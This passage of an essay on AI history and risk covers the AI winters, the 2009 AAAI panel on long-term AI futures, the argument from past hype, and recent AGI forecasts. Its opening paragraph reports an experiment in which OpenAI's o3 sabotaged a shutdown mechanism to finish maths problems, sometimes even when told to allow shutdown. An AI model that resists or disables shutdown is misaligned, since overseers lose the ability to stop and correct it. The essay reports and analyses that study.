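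Recent evidence shows goal-directed behaviour that depends heavily on instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the model explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that o3 was trying to finish its task, not to survive for its own sake. The defenders' argument depends on systems working around obstacles, as o3 did, but this behaviour does not require a goal beyond the task.

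Thinking of AI as a planner can also make the problem look easier than it is. If somebody adds keeping the vase intact to a planner's goal and describes its actions correctly, the planner cannot return a plan that breaks the vase. A written instruction to a trained model gives no such guarantee, as o3's seven acts of sabotage show.

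## What the winters did to researchers' views of AGI and AI risk

Few AI researchers took part in the early arguments about dangerous goal-directed machines. From the mid-1970s until the 2010s, most also said little in public about when human-level AI might arrive. In the 2000s, people began calling human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). People usually attribute the researchers' silence to the AI winters, which some still cite as a reason not to worry about AGI.

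### When researchers stopped forecasting

Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. He quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s how over-optimistic their schedule had been. When AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Patrick Winston, the head of the MIT lab, told a reporter in 1982 that he feared a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment. He also recalled that when money was short, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

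A simple explanation for why the forecasts stopped is that researchers had seen earlier ones fail. Nilsson wrote in 1995 that the field had turned from general problem solvers to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because building general intelligent systems was "very hard". The expert systems market collapsed more than a decade after the forecasts stopped, so its collapse cannot have caused the change. The funding cuts of the early 1970s are not an obvious cause either, because the field as a whole kept growing in the United States.

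The winter that began in the late 1980s probably did more to make AGI an embarrassing subject. In a chapter of AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Stuart Russell write that overpromising had led to several winters, that other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism, and that AI researchers "learned to be careful" and avoided speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role. The chapter is good evidence of a norm among academics, but not of any penalty for breaking it, because Conitzer and Russell name nobody who lost a job or a grant for talking about AGI. The worry about respectability was older than that winter. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability".

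The norm may have reinforced itself, because leaving a subject to novelists and futurists makes it look unserious, which gives researchers another reason to avoid it.

### Doubt, reluctance and dismissal

Accounts of this period often run together three attitudes, none of which implies the others:

- Doubt that AGI is near is a forecast. Somebody can hold it and still think that AGI would be very dangerous.
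- Reluctance to discuss AGI is a choice about what to say in public. A researcher may privately expect AGI soon and keep quiet to protect a reputation.
- Dismissal of the risk is a judgement that AGI would be easy to control, or that a disaster is too unlikely to deserve any work.

In Michie's 1972 survey, most respondents thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, yet about half of those who answered the question about a machine takeover did not call the risk negligible. Unless very different people answered the two questions, some respondents must have thought AGI was decades away without dismissing the risk.

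### The 2008–09 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members, who included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and David Waltz, who had once forecast human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were already writing about the dangers of AI, were not members.

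Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the results in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three groups considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. There was overall scepticism about this and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The report gives neither those reasons nor a date by which the members expected human-level AI.

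Even so, the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was. The other two groups dealt with near-term problems, such as malicious software that learns about its victims, and with law and ethics. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running Stanford project of that name back to the panel.

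The interim report does not mention AI winters or past hype. Its closest remark is that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace, given hopes and expectations over the years". About five years later, Bart Selman of Cornell, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings of risk had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He applied the word to those warnings, not to his own field's old promises.

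### Bad memories or weak methods?

By the time of Selman's slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds and thought that progress was accelerating. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs that relied on somebody to supply a description of the scene, as Winograd did for SHRDLU. Selman said that even Thrun's winning car drove "blind".

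This change of mind suggests that weak methods explain much of the earlier doubt. A researcher who doubted AGI because robots could not see had good reason to reconsider once they could. The history of the winters gave no such reason, since it was the same in 2014 as in 2009. But the effects of weak methods and of the winters are hard to separate completely, because weak methods helped cause the winters, and success may also make people less afraid of another one.

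The winters best explain why researchers avoided the subject and even the name "AI", since Conitzer and Russell connect both kinds of avoidance with the field's reputation. Doubts about dates for AGI were reasonable given what programs could do, so the winters aren't needed to explain them. The evidence that the winters led researchers to dismiss the risk is even weaker, because the 2009 panel did not cite them.

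### The argument from past hype

Muehlhauser undertook his study partly because he had met the view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Some people add a conclusion about risk, which makes the whole argument:

1. Researchers and companies overhyped AI in the past.
2. Today's claims about AGI resemble those earlier claims.
3. Today's claims are therefore probably overhyped.
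4. Work on the risks of AGI is therefore premature.

Two or three episodes are very little to generalise from. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the probability that the next episode will also be overhyped as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of past episodes and s is the number that were overhyped. The rule assumes that the episodes are all of the same kind and that there is no other evidence. If there were three episodes and all were overhyped, the probability is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. But the claims of the 1980s were mostly about narrow products, and historians dispute whether there was a separate winter in the 1970s. That leaves one clear episode of hype about human-level AI, the forecasts of 1957 to 1970. With only that episode, the probability is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, which is not far above the 50% that the rule gives with no history.

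Some of today's claims are as vague as the earlier ones. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on scoring AI predictions, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Other forecasts have a better basis than Simon's did. He extrapolated from a few programs that each did one kind of task, whereas forecasters can now track general models' scores on the same tests over time.

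Recent forecasts have also often been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, less than two years after the survey.

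The result favors a view Todd already held, since he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and 18 months is a short period for testing forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, found a more mixed record when it examined 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
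|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These test scores and revenue figures count against the rule of thumb that AI forecasts always predict progress too early. They do not show that AGI is near, because a system can achieve them without being AGI.

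The last step of the argument is the weakest, because even a distant danger can justify early work. Lee reports that in spring 2026 LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. That is roughly an even chance of AGI within 24 years. If people needed 30 years to learn how to control such systems, a start in 2026 would probably be too late. Nobody knows how long the work will take. Even a much smaller chance of early AGI could justify starting if the damage would be great enough.

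Work can also be premature if it depends on a design that is later replaced. Somebody who spent the 1980s making the goals of planners like STRIPS safer would have learned little about how to train a neural network. This is a good reason to choose early work that depends less on the system's design, rather than to wait.

### Money and status

Sceptics can reply that the people who make today's claims again stand to gain from them. Fortune (2025) noted that predictions of AGI by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Academics may exaggerate too. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) criticises some researchers for attributing general reasoning or even sentience to AI systems without good grounds. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name was already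 a marketing term in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which needed a label that would group diverse problems and appeal to a funder.

This is a good reason to discount what company leaders say. Todd's comparison suggests a modest discount, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. But much of the evidence does not depend on their word. Proof checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis regardless of who would profit from it. The superforecasters, whose standing depends on being accurate, underestimated progress.

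Researchers who urge caution have interests as well. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) uses the AI winters to advise language technology researchers to set realistic expectations, because the downsides of doing so are modest compared with those of a sudden collapse in public interest. This is sensible advice for protecting a field, but it considers only harm to the field. If researchers play down a real danger, most of the harm will fall on other people.

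### Views in 2025 and 2026

The AAAI's 2025 report includes a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover timing or risk, so someone who expected a new method to succeed within five years could have given the same answer. Respondents could also choose their topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may come from a smaller group with a special interest in AGI.

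Old loyalties to symbolic AI may have influenced some of the answers. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques used to reach human level. However, researchers have become less reluctant to speak out. Conitzer and Russell note that a good number of leading academics have broken with the norm and signed public statements, such as a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

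On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Different definitions explain part of the gap between his forecast and LEAP's median of 2050. Legg means a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. LEAP's AGI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI, but unlike Good, he has not moved his date later. In 2011 he already gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

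Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will come more slowly, at the pace of human and organisational change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents. The recent results in mathematics are compatible with this gap, since a computer can check a formal proof.

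Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that change will be fast, but they still take risk seriously. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. They base their doubts on present obstacles rather than past disappointments, so researchers can test their argument by measuring whether those obstacles are shrinking.
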